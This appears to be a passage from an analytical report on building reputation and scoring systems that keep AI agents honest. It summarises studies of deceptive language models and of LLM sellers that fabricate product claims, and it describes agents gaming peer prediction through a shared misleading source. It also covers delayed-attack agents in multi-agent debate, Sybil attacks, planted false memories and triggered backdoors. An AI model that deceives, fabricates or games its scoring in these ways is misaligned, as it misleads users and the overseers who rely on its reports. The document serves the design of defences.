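*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) gives a general model in which an expert receives evidence about the state of the world and reports to an evaluator, who later learns the truth and revises its opinion of the expert's ability. The expert cares only about that opinion and doesn't know its own ability. With two possible states and an expert that is right 70% of the time, honest reporting can be an equilibrium only if the prior probability of each state lies between 30% and 70%.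 Outside that range the expert can convey nothing. With finer-grained evidence, fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium for almost every prior. In the paper's main examples, the expert shifts its report towards what the evaluator already expects, because an extreme prediction is more likely to look poorly informed. In an earlier working paper, *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), the expert can credibly reveal which way its evidence points but not how strong it is.

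Ottaviani and Sørensen show that competition makes no difference to experts' incentive to report honestly if their evidence is independent and each cares about the expected value of its standing relative to the others. This holds even though an expert could stand out by being right where the others are wrong. The result does not cover contests in which the top-rated expert takes everything.

Asking R for a probability solves the problem in the patch case. Under the squared penalty, R does best by stating 63% after a failed test and 90% after a passed one, so the group can infer the test result. But the group must reward R for the score itself. In one of Ottaviani and Sørensen's models, an expert that knows its own ability and wants to look able states a more extreme probability than it believes, because abler experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs.

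An agent may also hide evidence to avoid looking biased. In Morris (2001), *Political Correctness*, an adviser has the same goals as the decision maker, who nevertheless suspects that the adviser may favour one option. Suppose half of the patches work, and the group thinks there is an even chance that R serves the patch's author and reports "works" every time. Otherwise, R reports the result of a test that is 70% accurate. A "works" from R raises the probability that the patch works from 50% to only 57%. It also damages R's reputation even when it is correct, because the group's belief that R is unbiased falls from 50% to 41% if the patch turns out to work, and to 23% if it doesn't. A "fails" raises that belief to 100%, since a biased R would never report it.

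An unbiased R that wants to be heard next time therefore has a reason to report "fails" on a patch that passed. Morris proves that if the adviser cares enough about later decisions, its advice on the current one conveys no information. But reputation also makes biased advisers less biased and helps the decision maker learn what kind of adviser it has, and Morris shows that either the benefits or the harm can prevail, depending on the numbers. He adds that a decision maker might sometimes gain by promising to ignore what the first round revealed about the adviser. A person might struggle to keep that promise, but a group of agents could write it into its rules for updating records.

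Requiring evidence that R can't fake doesn't fully solve this. *Self Censorship of Hard Information* shows that an agent that values its reputation may withhold genuine evidence if a biased agent would be more likely to disclose it. In the patch group, R might leave out a passing log to avoid looking like an agent that works for the author. R can't do this if the test software sends every log, good or bad.

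### Scoring reports against other reports

Scoring rules require the truth to be known eventually, but for some reports it never is, or finding it out takes as much work as the original task. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which scores a report by how well it predicts another agent's report. Suppose half of all patches work, and agents R and S each judge a patch correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. If R finds that a patch works, S will agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. The system therefore turns R's "works" into a 58% forecast that S will report "works", and its "fails" into a 42% forecast, and applies the squared penalty. If S is honest, R's average penalty is 0.244 for reporting honestly and 0.269 for reporting the opposite, so honesty is an equilibrium.

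Unfortunately it isn't the only one. If both agents report "works" every time without opening a file, each is penalized only 0.176. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) points out this weakness in existing versions of the method, and also notes that the original method requires knowing in advance how accurate the agents are. Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) avoids this requirement by asking each agent for its answer and a prediction of how the others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. But its guarantee requires a very large number of agents on each question, which would defeat the purpose of delegating the work to a few.

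Dasgupta and Ghosh designed their mechanism for crowd workers who label images and students who grade each other's assignments. It pays an agent for agreeing with a colleague on the same task and subtracts the agreement one would expect anyway, estimated from the two agents' reports on different tasks. R and S agree 58% of the time on the same patch and 50% of the time on different patches, so each earns 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08. Two agents that always report "works" agree 100% of the time in both comparisons and earn nothing.

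The mechanism also pays for effort. On evenly split patches, two independent agents with accuracies a and b each earn 2(a − ½)(b − ½) on average, so an agent that guesses earns zero on average. If R improves from 70% to 90% while S stays at 70%, R's average payment doubles from 0.08 to 0.16. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays the agents more.

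In their model, an agent that makes no effort guesses at random. This leaves out the danger that two agents share a misleading source, which matters a great deal for AI agents. Suppose R and S both copy the patch author's summary, which claims success for half of the patches, regardless of whether they work. The two agree on every patch, and across different patches they agree half of the time, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is more than six times what two honest agents earn, and as much as two perfectly accurate agents would earn.

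Dasgupta and Ghosh show that if there is any chance, however small, that a task includes an agent that reports honestly and does better than guessing, full effort and honesty become essentially the only equilibrium. This result fails when agents can copy a shared source. Suppose all of R's colleagues copy the summary except for one honest agent with 70% accuracy. If R copies too, it earns 0.5 whenever the mechanism compares it with another copier, and nothing when it is compared with the honest agent. If R does its own work instead, it earns nothing against copiers and 0.08 against the honest agent. Honest work therefore earns more only if the honest agent supplies more than 86% of the comparisons. With a perfectly accurate honest agent, the share would still have to exceed 71%, and a group with that many trusted reports would hardly need the others.

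### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction on language models that write long answers, for which counting agreements would make little sense. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how probable participant t's answer is, first alone and then with participant s's answer in view. Participant s earns

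log Pr(answer of t | answer of s) − log Pr(answer of t).

An agent earns more the better its answer helps the expert predict what others wrote. The expert doesn't need to know whether any of the answers are correct.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first damaged an 8-billion-parameter model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it, without an answer key, to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. The questions came from a pool of about 37,000 across 85 subjects. The model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on a 7-billion-parameter judge's direct ratings of each answer worked less well.

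Small experts also did well in evaluation. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, whereas judges did worse than guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it relies heavily on the answer it is shown. A misleading answer would then harm the expert's predictions more and earn a lower score.

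The detailed results fit this pattern less neatly. When Qiu and colleagues compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the pairing, where chance would give 50%. The best result came from an expert larger than the participants. Results also varied widely by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical subjects, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. Peer prediction seems best suited to questions that an agent can work out, as the patch group's usually are, and risky for questions of fact.

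Deceivers also did better when other agents deceived too. With four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but when two or three of the four deceived, the deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert of 360 million parameters, honest participants still mostly scored better, though results were mixed when there were three deceivers. The paper's theorems cover only a single deceiver.

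One of those theorems allows agents to start from different beliefs, provided that the participants and the experts are numerous and diverse. The number it requires depends on how much one answer can reveal about another and how much the agents' beliefs differ. For a yes-or-no question, if these two quantities add up to 1, the bound for keeping the gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% probability is about 630 participants and as many experts. Fewer may well be enough, but the theorem is of little use for groups of four with one expert, and much of the evidence comes from such groups.

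The tests of the method were also limited. The main models date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the deceptive ones were prompted to deceive, though results were similar for a model that had learned to mislead through ordinary training on human feedback. Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of answers they had already scored. A model that kept producing new answers and receiving scores for them during training would have more chances to learn what the expert rewards by mistake.

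### Do AI agents respond to these incentives?

The condition for repeated honesty assumes that the agent values its future standing. A company that rents out agents does, because it loses customers when its agents lose credibility. But R itself may exist only for its current task, without memory of earlier tasks or a stake in later ones. In that case D is close to zero for R, and the penalty works only if the company passes it on by retraining or replacing R. The penalty won't work on the company either if it can relaunch R under a new name. But an agent with no interest in its standing also has no reason to hide a failed test to look good. If it gains nothing else from a false report, g is zero and it needs no penalty to be honest.

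The agent must also connect the penalty with what it did. Theorists assume that agents do this, but it is doubtful that language models do. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that losing sales barely reduced fabrication by AI sellers until a note prompted them to reconsider their behaviour.

Training can replace both foresight and understanding. If developers reward honest reports during training, an agent can become more honest without reasoning about its future, as the model did in Qiu and colleagues' experiment. But the patch group can't retrain another company's agent, and training on a flawed score makes an agent better at exploiting the flaw. For example, an agent rewarded for agreeing with its peers may learn to give the answer that similar models tend to give, whether or not it is right.

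The most doubtful assumption is that agents make independent errors. Human workers usually have to coordinate before they can copy the same misleading source, but copies of one AI model may misread a patch in the same way without exchanging a message. A group of five agents may therefore contain far fewer than five independent opinions. Qiu and colleagues also tested participants from three model families and again found that small experts did best at telling honest answers from deceptive ones, so mixing models is worth trying. But it doesn't ensure independence, since different models may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. Peer prediction can't detect an error that all the agents share, and may reward them well for it, so the group has to run the patch to find such errors.

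## How should a reputation system for agents be built?

When a patch that R approved fails, whoever ran it learns something about R as well as the patch. To use that knowledge, the designer of a reputation system has to decide what the system observes, how it turns observations into a score, how quickly old conduct loses weight, and what the score affects.

### What the system observes

The best thing to observe is a checked outcome, such as a patch that breaks the program a week later. But the record is lopsided if the group installs only the patches it believes in. It then discovers R's false "works" reports but rarely its false "fails" reports, because nobody runs a rejected patch. An agent that reports "fails" whenever it is unsure therefore builds an excellent record. To prevent this, the group has to test some rejected patches too.

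When nobody can check outcomes, a reputation system depends on ratings from other participants, who may be mistaken or colluding. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings beforehand by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious.

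One defence is to weight each rating by the rater's own standing. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed this for file-sharing networks, where some participants (peers) offered fake files. Each peer counts its good downloads from every other peer, subtracts the bad ones, and sets negative totals to zero. It then scales the totals into shares that add up to 1. A peer's overall trust is the sum of the shares that others give it, each multiplied by the giver's own overall trust. Since each peer's trust depends on the others' trust, the algorithm repeats the calculation until the values barely change.

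Colluders can exploit this. Suppose X and Y give all their trust to each other, while everyone else gives the pair 5% of theirs. Trust flows into the pair but never out, so after repeated rounds X and Y hold all of it. EigenTrust therefore gives a fixed share of trust in every round to a few peers whom the designers already trust. If that share is 15%, the pair ends up with 22% of all trust instead of 100%, which is still over four times what the others gave it. Kamvar and colleagues report that the algorithm worked well in simulations even when up to 70% of peers colluded, but they stress that no colluder may be among the pre-trusted peers.

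EigenTrust scores are also only relative, so R may rank above S even if both are mediocre. The method assumes that a peer that provides good files also rates others honestly, which is doubtful for AI agents. An agent could be excellent at checking patches and still rate copies of its own model too generously, so it needs a separate score for how well it rates others.

### From a record to a score

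The simplest score is the share of reports that were right, but it treats one success out of one as perfection. The Beta rule of Jøsang and Ismail avoids this. For an agent with r right and s wrong reports, the score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

This is the agent's expected accuracy if every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally likely before its first report. A newcomer scores 0.5. An agent that was right 7 times out of 10 scores 8/12, or 0.67, and one that was right 70 times out of 100 scores 71/102, or 0.70.

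The two scores are close, but the evidence for one is stronger. After 7 right out of 10, there is an 11% chance that the agent's true accuracy is below one half. After 70 out of 100, that chance is negligible. The score alone hides this difference, so the system should also show the number of reports.

A reputation system can also weight reports by how much is at stake. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving feedback on valuable transactions more weight, so that many trivial ones can't dominate the score. With equal weights, a deceiver that reports accurately on nine trivial patches and falsely on a critical tenth scores 10/12, or 0.83. If the critical patch counts ten times as much, the deceiver scores 10/21, or 0.48. The designer must set these weights before the outcomes are known and judge correctly which patches are critical.

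### How fast old conduct should fade

The plain Beta rule assumes that an agent's accuracy never changes, which ElSalamouny et al. (2009) call a static model. The rule reacts very slowly when an agent does change. An agent that has been right 95 times out of 100 and then fails ten times in a row still scores 96/112, or 0.86. Its score would fall to 0.5 only after 90 consecutive failures.

Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor. With a factor of 0.9, each new report multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by 0.9. The total evidence can never exceed the equivalent of ten reports, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent with a long record of 95% accuracy has the equivalent of 9.5 right reports and 0.5 wrong ones. Ten consecutive failures reduce the right reports to 3.3 and raise the wrong ones to 6.7, so the score falls to (3.3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.36. Seven failures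 are enough to bring it below 0.5.

Forgetting lowers the scores of reliable agents. Under the plain rule, the 95% agent scores 0.94 after its first 100 reports. With forgetting, it averages about 0.88, and even an agent that never errs can't score above 11/12, or 0.92. A single mistake then takes the 95% agent from 0.88 to 0.80, while under the plain rule it would lose about 0.01.

The scores also become noisier. Suppose R is right 70% of the time and a colleague is right 80% of the time. After 100 reports each, the plain rule ranks R above the colleague in about 5% of cases. With a factor of 0.9, R ranks higher about a quarter of the time, however long both have worked. A factor of 0.9 therefore suits agents that may change within days, while a factor nearer to 1 is better for those that stay the same for months.

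Forgetting helps deceivers too. The agent whose score fell to 0.36 needs only ten correct reports to return to 0.72, and it can choose easy ones. A designer can make scores fall faster than they rise, but then an honest agent also takes longer to recover from a run of bad luck.

### What the score changes

A score can change how much an agent's report counts, how prominently the system shows it, or what the agent may do at all.

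The most direct use of a reputation score is to weight votes, but the weights are easy to get wrong. Many systems multiply each vote by the sender's score, so two agents that score 0.6 outvote one that scores 0.9. If a score is the chance of being right and the agents err independently, the vote of the agent at 0.9 should count for more than the other two combined. It carries odds of 9 to 1, while even five agents at 0.6 together reach only 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1. Multiplying by the score also gives an agent that guesses at random half as much influence as one that is always right, although a guess carries no information.

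Visibility matters where people or agents choose among many senders. A search agent might list well-rated sellers first, so a seller with a low score loses customers even though nobody forbids it to sell. Access rules are stricter, since the group could let only agents above 0.9 approve patches to the payment system. Such a threshold turns a small difference in score into a large difference in rights, so an agent at 0.89 has a strong incentive to collect a few easy successes. Gradual rules reduce that incentive, but they leave a bad agent with some influence.

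### A marketplace that sees only complaints

Online sellers know more about their goods than the platform does. Yang and colleagues tested in 2026 whether a platform can make reputation work despite this. They built a simulated marketplace from real catalogues covering 3,350 brands and almost 800,000 products, and had a language model play each seller. The seller saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. Any attribute it added that the catalogue didn't support counted as fabricated.

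Telling sellers to list only genuine attributes did not prevent this. When the prompt also put them under competitive pressure, they fabricated at rates of 63% to 80% (150 listings per figure). However, the prompts contained conflicting instructions. One version told the seller that beating competitors was its only objective, and another ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers". Of the six wordings of the honesty instruction that Yang and colleagues tried, only a warning that fabrication would damage the seller's reputation helped much, and only with two of the four models. Fabrication remained negligible among sellers whose products differed from their rivals'.

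Lying also helped sellers. Language models acting as buyers chose a listing padded with false features over the honest one in at least 80% of comparisons.

The platform sees only the complaint rate, D. (This D has nothing to do with the discount factor in the condition for repeated honesty.) If H is the harm a seller does, then

D = p_det·H + p_false·(1 − H) + noise,

where p_det is the probability that a misled buyer complains and p_false is the probability that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. H rises with the share of fabricated claims and with the seller's reputation r, because trusted sellers reach more buyers. Reputation runs from 0 to 1 and drifts back towards 1 each round unless the platform imposes a penalty. Yang and colleagues set the penalty at

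c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ).

The constant c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ protects honest sellers, who receive some mistaken complaints whatever they do. In the main setting, 5% of satisfied buyers complain and τ is 7.5%, so the platform ignores complaint rates up to that level. A penalty on every complaint would keep an honest seller's reputation permanently below 1. The platform can estimate the normal rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, if nearly honest sellers are the largest group in the market.

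The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise a trusted seller less, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. They set λ at about 3.6, so the factor is 4.6 for a seller with full reputation and 2.8 for one at 0.5. If c is 1 and 17.5% of buyers complain, the first loses 0.46 of its reputation and the second 0.28. The platform can't measure how much scrutiny declines, because it never learns which buyers were misled. The simulated buyers follow the same assumed curve that determined λ, so the experiment favours this penalty over its rivals.

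Yang and colleagues compared the new penalty with five other active penalties, each over thirty random draws of the market. Honest sellers kept 100% of their sales under the new penalty and 89% to 96% under the others. They kept 96% under both the Beta rule and a rule that gives more weight to recent complaints. They kept only 89% under the new penalty without its threshold, τ, so much of the protection comes from that threshold. With all four models, the full penalty also best limited the combined harm to buyers and honest sellers.

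### The penalty and the note

In the comparison of penalties, every seller received a note whenever its reputation fell. A separate six-round experiment tested the note's effect by comparing four versions of the market: one with no penalty and no note, one with a neutral note about layout and workflow but no penalty, one with the neutral note and the penalty, and one with the real note and the penalty. The neutral note made almost no difference, and neither did adding the penalty to it.

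When the real note stayed in the seller's context after the first fall in reputation, fabrication fell by 57 to 62 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 to 34 points in GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. When the note appeared only in the round after each fall, sellers repeatedly became honest until their reputation recovered and then fabricated again.

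Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, but the sellers may just have been following the note's instructions. The note never mentions honesty, but it tells the seller that its last change is hurting it and adds, "Reverse that specific change this round." A seller that obeys will remove its false claims. The experiment also has no condition in which sellers receive this note without a penalty. Yang and colleagues mention that when the note appeared every round, sellers became honest even where lying had no consequences, so the text itself probably caused much of the change. Explaining in every prompt how fabrication leads to lost sales worked less well, leaving fabrication near 50%.

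A falling reputation reduces a dishonest seller's sales whether or not the seller reacts, so reputation can protect buyers even from an agent that learns nothing from it. To change the agent's conduct as well, the platform should promptly tell the agent about each loss of reputation and what conduct caused it. The platform can send this message to a seller run by another company, but it can't make that seller read it.

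Sellers may also exploit the threshold. When Yang and colleagues told the models to fabricate as much as they could without triggering the penalty, the models, which did not know the exact threshold, fabricated 47% to 77% of their additions and lost their reputation. A perfectly calculating seller would stay just below the threshold and mislead about 2.3% of buyers without penalty. That figure rises to 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and to 12.5% if mistaken complaints quadruple to 20%.

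The system fails altogether once p_det falls to τ, because even a seller that misleads every buyer then has a complaint rate of only p_det, which the platform ignores as noise. With τ at 7.5%, this happens when 7.5% or fewer of misled buyers complain. A harsher penalty doesn't help, because the platform never applies it. The platform needs better evidence, such as test purchases.

All four models are old by late-2026 standards, and a stronger model might find the threshold by experiment. Yang and colleagues did not test collusion either. In their simulation, complaints come only from misled buyers and honest mistakes. Real sellers could file false complaints to push a rival over the threshold, or agree to raise everyone's complaint rate so that the platform mistakes fraud for noise.

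### Using reputation to combine answers

Reputation affects who gets customers in the marketplace, and it can also determine whose answer a group accepts. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies reputation to multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer the same question, may discuss it, and then combine their answers. The method is designed to withstand agents that build up a good record and then attack, so it evaluates each answer before using the sender's record.

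MiniRep first estimates an answer's quality from its agreement with other answers and a rating by a small verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained to recognise correct answers. Answers from copies of the same model count as one source of agreement. A second, much smaller network checks for signs of an attack, such as text telling other agents to ignore their instructions. MiniRep can then block suspicious answers, up to 30% of the group.

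The second step sets the weights. Leaving out some further reductions, an agent's weight is

past weight × exp(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk).

In MiniRep, an answer whose quality is 0.3 above the median multiplies its sender's past weight by about 2.5. A blocked answer of median quality cuts that weight to less than a hundred-thousandth of its previous value, including the extra reduction for blocked answers. MiniRep also caps the total weight of copies of one model, so three equally weighted copies count as 1.11 agents instead of three. It then selects seven of the ten agents and combines their answers.

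MiniRep updates its records after the group has answered. It keeps a long-term and a recent average of each agent's quality. The recent average moves 30% of the way towards a worse result but only 8% of the way towards a better one, so undoing half the damage from one bad answer takes about nine good ones. If an agent's answer is blocked but readable, MiniRep also restricts that agent for at least three tasks. The agent's record of suspicious conduct starts to fade faster only after several acceptable answers in a row.

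Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep on 100 tasks each from MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval Pro (programming) and GoEmotions (labelling the emotions in a text). Each group had ten agents, three of them malicious, built from models such as Qwen-Max, Kimi and DeepSeek. Four mixtures of models, four choices of attackers and seven attacks gave 112 conditions per dataset. In some attacks, the malicious agents agreed on a wrong answer, or argued for it in different ways. In others, they behaved honestly for 30 tasks before attacking, or changed one arithmetic operation or limit in a correct answer. The table gives average scores in percent, first without an attack and then under attack.

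| Task and measure | Equal votes | Beta | EigenTrust | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, correct answers | 59.3 / 43.8 | 55.3 / 54.4 | 56.0 / 42.0 | 66.8 / 62.0 |
| HumanEval Pro, working programs | 79.5 / 51.8 | 76.8 / 73.9 | 76.5 / 77.9 | 77.8 / 78.2 |
| GoEmotions, exactly right | 18.5 / 10.7 | 21.5 / 19.6 | 17.8 / 12.4 | 21.8 / 21.2 |
| GoEmotions, partial credit | 36.4 / 27.9 | 35.9 / 34.9 | 35.3 / 28.5 | 34.4 / 33.9 |

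Even the simple Beta rule prevented most of the damage. On programming tasks, the attacks lowered the score by about 28 points under equal votes but by only 3 under Beta. When nobody attacked, equal votes did best on programming, so reputation lowered scores in some groups. The EigenTrust column is a poor test of the original algorithm because the agents did not rate each other and every rater received the same feedback.

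MiniRep's clearest advantage was on MATH, where it beat every other method in 84 of the 112 conditions. It was already 7.5 points ahead of the best alternative without any attacks, so much of this advantage has little to do with them. The attacks turned a correct final answer into a wrong one on 8.9% of tasks under MiniRep and only 5.8% under Beta, but MiniRep stayed ahead because it started so much higher.

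The verifier is the most likely reason. MiniRep uses the verifier's assessment before choosing an answer, while the other reputation methods use it only afterwards, to update their records. Zhang and colleagues did not compare MiniRep with a version that has the verifier but no memory, which would be a fair test of reputation. The Beta comparison also weighted votes by the score, which gives good agents too little influence. The MATH result therefore supports checking answers before counting them, but it doesn't show how much memory adds.

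Agents' track records mattered more clearly when attacks began after 30 honest tasks. In one programming group, some of the strongest agents turned malicious together. There, 45% of programs worked with equal votes, 75% with Beta and 81% with MiniRep. Across eight comparisons with delayed attacks, MiniRep beat the best alternative five times, tied twice and lost once. Its margins were only one to three points.

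MiniRep did worse in MATH groups made up of weaker models, where it scored 35.7%, just below Beta's 36.0%. Its attack detector flagged only about 35% of malicious answers on MATH and about 10% on programming tasks, so MiniRep's good results came mostly from judging quality rather than recognising attackers. The verifier rated 98% of malicious MATH answers as poor, but it did the same to about 45% of the other answers, some of which were wrong.

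The agents did not debate in these tests, despite the method's name. Zhang and colleagues collected each agent's answer once and gave the same answers to every method, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out persuasion. They do not claim statistical significance, because the 112 conditions reuse the same 100 tasks. MiniRep also needs to know which agents are copies of the same model, and agents can hide this. In the main delayed attack, the attackers never returned to honest work, so it did not test the recovery rules against an agent that repeatedly attacks and then repairs its record.

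### One score or several

These test results show why a general score can mislead. On MATH, Kimi ranked first of seven models and MiniMax second. On GoEmotions and HumanEval Pro, a coding test, they ranked sixth and seventh. A system that trusted Kimi with code because of its mathematics results would have chosen one of the two lowest-ranked models.

Scores should therefore be specific to a topic. R's record, for example, was uneven across interface patches and parallel code. Writing patches and checking them also need separate scores, since an agent can be good at one and poor at the other.

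Splitting a record by topic leaves less evidence for each topic. An agent with 20 reports spread evenly across ten topics has only two in each, and two correct reports are enough for a Beta score of 0.75. A sensible compromise is to start each topic from the agent's general record instead of from 0.5. Suppose the group treats R's overall 70% as ten earlier reports on parallel code, seven of them correct. If R then gets 5 of 10 right, its score for parallel code is (7 + 5)/20, or 0.60. Further reports will bring that score closer to R's true rate on such code, 50%.

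The model version matters too, because R's owner can replace the model behind the record. When that happens, the group can shrink the old record. Erasing it would discard useful evidence if the change was small, and keeping it in full would give a weaker model too high a score. If 95 right out of 100 counts only as 9.5 out of 10, the new version starts at 0.88, and ten failures bring it down to 0.48. With the full record, ten failures would leave it at 0.86. This works only if the owner announces the change or someone notices it. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a change of model during a run.

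### When agents work for the score

Once a score brings influence or income, agents and their owners have a reason to raise it by any means that works. R can raise its score without becoming more accurate. If it is right on 70 of 100 ordinary patches and then reviews 50 trivial ones, getting almost all of them right, its Beta score rises from 0.70 to 0.79, even though it is still right on only 70% of ordinary patches. Keeping a separate score for each level of difficulty would prevent this, provided that R can't choose which patches count as difficult.

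Estimated quality is easier to exploit than checked outcomes. MiniRep's quality score directly includes agreement with other answers, and the verifier's input also includes how many agents gave each answer. As with peer prediction, an agent can therefore do well by giving the answer it expects from the others, even if that answer is a shared mistake. An owner could also train an agent to write answers that the small verifier rates highly, and Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers that know how the verifier works.

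Hazard and Singh (2009) propose judging reputation systems by how they respond to a strategic agent that maximises its own gain. The patch group could test its system this way before relying on the scores by telling a capable agent the rules, rewarding it for a high score, and separately measuring its accuracy on patches it didn't choose. After launch, the group can keep some audits out of the score. If scores rise while accuracy in those audits stays the same, the agents are learning the scoring rule instead of getting better at checking patches.

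## Can an AI agent carry a reputation?

A reputation score belongs to a name, but R's owner can replace any or all of what is behind that name (the model, prompt, tools and stored notes) without telling the patch group. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that this makes reputation the wrong tool for governing language-model agents, however carefully a designer computes the scores.

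The paper describes reputation as a loop. An agent's conduct produces a record, the record affects how much others rely on the agent, and the tasks they then give it produce more conduct. Rewards and penalties give the agent a reason to behave well. The paper's title compares an agent to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose separate identity states share one name and one credit history.

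### Eight preconditions

Hu and colleagues draw eight preconditions for this loop from game theory, evolutionary biology and economics. In the table, R's owner keeps the name but installs a cheaper model, rewrites the prompt or wipes the memory.

| Precondition | What it requires | R after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The party that earned the ratings must still be the one acting | The name survives, but with a new model the ratings describe a system that no longer runs |
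| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct must predict later conduct | A new model or prompt may be right 55% of the time instead of 70% |
| Repeated interaction | The same parties must meet again | The group still deals with "R", but the old model never meets the colleagues it misled |
| Memory | Both the agent and the community must remember | A wipe removes R's knowledge of its penalties, while the group keeps its own record |
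| Observability | Others must see the conduct or hear of it reliably | The group can still check verdicts, but it can't see the replacement |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad reputation must hurt enough to change conduct | The new model never experienced the old penalty, though the owner may still lose customers |
| Costly identity | A fresh name must be expensive | The owner can relaunch R as "R2" for almost nothing |
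| Social learning | Others must see the penalty and adjust | Colleague S learns nothing from R's fall unless someone adds it to S's instructions or training |

The three changes aren't equally damaging. If R judges each patch independently, wiping its memory hardly affects its accuracy, but switching to a new model can change that accuracy completely.

Owners can exploit these gaps. An owner can run a worse model under a well-rated name, or drop a bad record by starting again under a new one. Another owner can copy a trusted agent and alter the copy, which customers may trust because it resembles the original. An agent can also complete thousands of trivial tasks within hours and use the resulting record to cheat on one valuable task.

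### The price of a name

Hu and colleagues rely on a 2001 result by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick. They showed that when anyone can take a new name for free, no arrangement sustains more cooperation than one that treats newcomers worse at first, whether or not they are honest.

In the earlier example of repeated honesty, R gained 1 from a false report, being believed was worth 0.2 per round, and the discount factor was 0.9. If the group believes newcomers immediately, R can lie, return under a new name and lose nothing. Suppose instead that the group detects every lie but ignores every newcomer for k rounds. Starting again then costs R

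0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ᵏ) = 1.8 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ),

which first exceeds 1 at k = 8. Honest newcomers have to wait eight rounds too, and lose 57% of what being believed from the start would have been worth. An entry fee of about 1.1 per name would deter R equally well. It would burden honest newcomers about as much, but the group could use their reports at once.

When names are free, one party can also pose as many. John Douceur named this the Sybil attack in 2002. Suppose R has ten ratings, seven of 100 and three of 0, so its average is 70. Its owner opens 20 accounts, and each rates R at 100. The average rises to (700 + 2,000)/30 = 90, although R has checked no more patches. The Beta rule doesn't prevent this, because it counts the fake ratings as evidence and raises R's score from 0.67 to 0.88.

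A better scoring formula can't solve this problem in general. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no reputation function is symmetric, nontrivial and immune to fake identities. Symmetric means that scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, with no rater assumed in advance to be real, and nontrivial means that agents don't all get the same score. An attacker can defeat such a function by creating a fake twin of every agent and having the twins rate each other exactly as the originals do. The best agent and its twin then have identical places in the pattern, so the attacker controls an agent with the same score as the best one.

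The theorem doesn't rule out asymmetric systems, such as EigenTrust, which relies on pre-trusted peers. Limiting the number of accounts or charging for each one also weakens the attack.

### What fails by nature and what nobody enforces

Some preconditions fail because of how today's agents work. A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so a penalty does not change them. Notes about the penalty can influence the model, but the operator can delete them. Sensitivity to sanctions, the agent's own memory and social learning therefore depend on what someone puts into the agent's context or training. The sellers in the marketplace experiment, for example, changed their conduct reliably only while a note about their reputation stayed in their context. Hu and colleagues reply that continual learning would replace this problem with another, because the agent's conduct would keep shifting.

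The remaining preconditions go unmet mostly because nobody enforces them. Software is easy to copy, but registering a copy under a new name is easy only because the registry allows it. Owners replace models without notice where no rule requires them to announce the change. Repeated interaction and the community's memory need only a lasting record and a party that remains accountable for it.

Behavioural continuity falls in between. R's conduct can change even when its owner changes nothing. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents through ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2%. They also point to models that behave well until a particular trigger appears. A good record on ordinary patches doesn't show how R would respond to a trigger it has never encountered.

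Ordinary variation is less of a problem, because a record needs only a stable rate of success. In the discussion thread on *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for agent registries, one commenter objects that ratings are useless because an agent never produces the same output twice. But if R keeps being right on about 70% of patches, its rating is still useful, even though nobody can predict which ones.

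Hu and colleagues themselves say that reputation both informs others and gives the rated party a reason to behave. The main weakness of the argument is that only the second function requires an agent that remembers its penalties and cares about them. A group that knows R was right on 70 of its last 100 patches can discount R's next verdict correctly even if R does not know its score. This requires the system behind the name to stay reasonably stable and the group to be able to check outcomes.

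Copying can even help with prediction. If five customers run identical copies of R on similar patches, they can pool the checked outcomes in one record, which gives them five times as much evidence as any of them would have alone.

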